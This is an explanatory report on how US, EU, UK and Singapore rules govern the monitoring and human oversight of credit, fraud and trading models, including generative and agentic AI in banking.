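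The consultancy Patomak notes in its comparison, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, that the agencies also removed the term "model owner" and the explicit duties of boards. It advises banks to keep written procedures for monitoring and suggests they may want to keep annual reviews for their most important models.

The agencies made the change because one set of practices does not suit every bank. A small lender with one stable scorecard may learn little from a full validation each year. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually. But a model's materiality is a poor guide to how quickly it can fail. A yearly review would have missed Equifax's three-week fault whatever the size of the bank using the scores.

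### When a bank ignores the guidance

Non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism" by itself. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for stopping its monthly PSI report, but can act if the bank breaks a lending law or if unmonitored scores lead it to make loans that endanger it.

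The definition of "unsafe or unsound" therefore matters more. The OCC and FDIC completed a rule defining the term on 10 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. Their October 2025 proposal required actual or likely material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A scorecard that refuses 2,000 creditworthy applicants a year would probably not meet that test. Consumer law protects some of these applicants, as the Equifax orders show.

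FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the agencies to reverse recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but her objection also applies to monitoring AI outputs. Monitoring is meant to find faults before they do serious damage, so a supervisor who has to wait for evidence of serious damage can do little to enforce it.

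The agencies are similarly loosening their guidance on vendors. They proposed a new text in September 2026. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that ignoring it would not in itself lead to supervisory action.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agencies say both are new and changing rapidly, but they still expect each bank to decide what controls such systems need. The guidance does cover other machine-learning models, such as a fraud model built from decision trees.

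The guidance can cover one part of a loan decision and not another. Suppose a generative model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes a monthly income of $2,520 to an ordinary scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard, including the quality of its inputs, but not the model that produced the income figure.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in May that supervisors must keep adapting to rapid change (ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026)). American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules for statistical models fit language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, and the bank has no agreed standard to cite. The article also warns that when one agent's output becomes another's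 input, an error can spread through the whole process.

None of the ECB's 13 banks used generative AI for scoring itself, so the gap matters less there than in the systems around it. But according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the OCC expected in spring 2026 that banks might use generative and agentic AI more for important financial decisions.

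In April the three federal agencies promised to issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) points out, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, acted first. Their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). By October, the federal agencies were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, but were not yet telling them what to do (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

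On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests ranking them by the consequences of a failure and by how much they do on their own, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is more sensible than the April definition, which leaves out rule-based software however much damage it can do.

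Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains two kinds of human control in the OCC's framework. A person "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may ask whether this person has enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Examiners may look especially closely at real-time credit decisions and at systems that release payments held for suspected fraud, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

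Under the framework, validating a system once may also not be enough if it can give different answers to the same question. This complicates paired re-scoring, where even one unexplained difference was worth investigating. Suppose a bank runs the old version of its statement reader twice on 1,000 applications and the incomes differ on 12. If the new version differs from the old one on 15 applications, chance could explain the result. If it differs on 40, the excess of 28 is nearly four standard errors, and the bank should look for a cause.

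The framework shows banks what examiners may ask, but it creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score as a high-risk use of AI. The same entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list does not include trading or scoring companies for loans. A provider can sometimes exempt a listed system that performs only a minor task, but not one that profiles people, as personal credit scoring does.

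The simplest scorecards may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, but do not clearly settle whether credit scoring is among them.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that leaves its scorecard unchanged could therefore remain exempt for years.

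**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to review every credit decision. A lender could approve or refuse 10,000 small loans a day automatically, provided a trained person can reverse a refusal and halt the system. Seeded cases would show whether the oversight works, but the Act does not require them.

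**Article 26** applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. It must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that use as instructed may pose a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights
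- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

Six months is too short a time to keep credit-scoring logs, because a lender may delete them before it can tell whether a borrower defaulted within twelve months. The lender would then know about a default but might no longer know which inputs produced the score. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer.

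Article 26 also lets financial institutions meet its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, for example, banks should continuously monitor the quality of an automated credit model's outputs and correct problems promptly. The guidelines leave the choice of measures and limits to the bank, much as SR 26-2 does.

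Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both provider and deployer. A vendor depends on lenders for much of this data, because only they know who repaid. If ten lenders use a vendor's score and only two share their outcomes, the vendor may miss a decline in the score's performance among the other eight lenders' borrowers. Financial institutions can make this monitoring part of their existing systems.

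These duties do not apply to fraud models, but EU payment rules can impose a different one. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets a bank skip the extra identity check on an online card payment if its risk analysis finds the payment low-risk and its fraud rate stays below a set level. For payments of up to €100, the limit is 0.13% of the value of such payments. The bank must calculate the rate every quarter, and it loses the exemption if the rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row. Few other rules set both a numerical limit for a monitored measure and a consequence for exceeding it. However, the rate measures only missed fraud, so a bank could stay within the limit by blocking far too many genuine customers.

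### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to credit scores. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

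In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted SCHUFA to disclose how it had scored her and delete data she considered wrong. The court rejected the argument that the bureau only calculated a number and the lender made the decision. Under that argument, neither company might have to explain the decision, because the bureau would not have made it and the lender might not know how the score worked.

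The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with a low bureau score, while another refuses 550 after looking at income and savings. The first lender's refusal rate resembles the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. For the second lender, the score may be only one consideration. Adding a loan officer who approves every recommendation would not help the first lender, because the score would still determine the outcome.

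In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but people could still ask for human intervention.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, goes further for the loans it covers, which exclude mortgages. From 20 November 2026, member states must give consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. The right applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by showing that a loan officer was involved. The consumer can ask for an explanation and a review.

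### The UK and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to test that models work correctly in live systems, monitor performance against set limits and name a senior manager responsible for model risk. It also asks them to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. Unlike SR 26-2, the 2023 text of SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. SS1/23 sets expectations rather than law, but it does not say that banks can ignore them without criticism.

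The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Firms may now automate most of their significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it would probably still count if the reviewer accepts every score.

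The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The proposal explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents, which makes it closer to the OCC's November framework than to SR 26-2. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rank each use by its impact, complexity and how far they rely on it, and apply matching controls, including human oversight, monitoring after release and control of changes. They would have twelve months to adapt. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider poor compliance when it assesses an institution's risk.

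| Jurisdiction and use | Must the firm monitor outputs? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Is the rule binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, credit | SR 26-2 recommends it, mainly for large banks | No general right to human review | No, but unsafe practices and violations of law can bring action |
| US, fraud | As for credit | No general rule | As for credit |
| US, trading | Yes, brokers must control orders before they reach the market | Surveillance staff must receive immediate trade reports | Yes, under the market access rule |
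| EU, credit to people | Yes under the AI Act, from 2 December 2027; banks can comply through financial law | Yes under the AI Act from that date; many consumers already have a right to human review | Yes |
| EU, fraud | Not under the AI Act; quarterly fraud rates if a bank uses the low-risk payment exemption | Under the GDPR, for many solely automated decisions with significant effects | Yes, where these rules apply |
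| EU, trading | Yes, in real time | Yes, including a kill switch | Yes, under RTS 6 |
| UK, credit and fraud | SS1/23 expects it from banks with approved internal capital models | Yes, for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Data law is binding; SS1/23 sets expectations |
| UK, trading | Yes, in real time | Yes, including a kill switch | Yes, under the UK version of RTS 6 |
| Singapore, all three uses | Yes, in the 2025 proposal | Human oversight in proportion to risk, in the 2025 proposal | No, but compliance can affect the supervisor's risk assessment |
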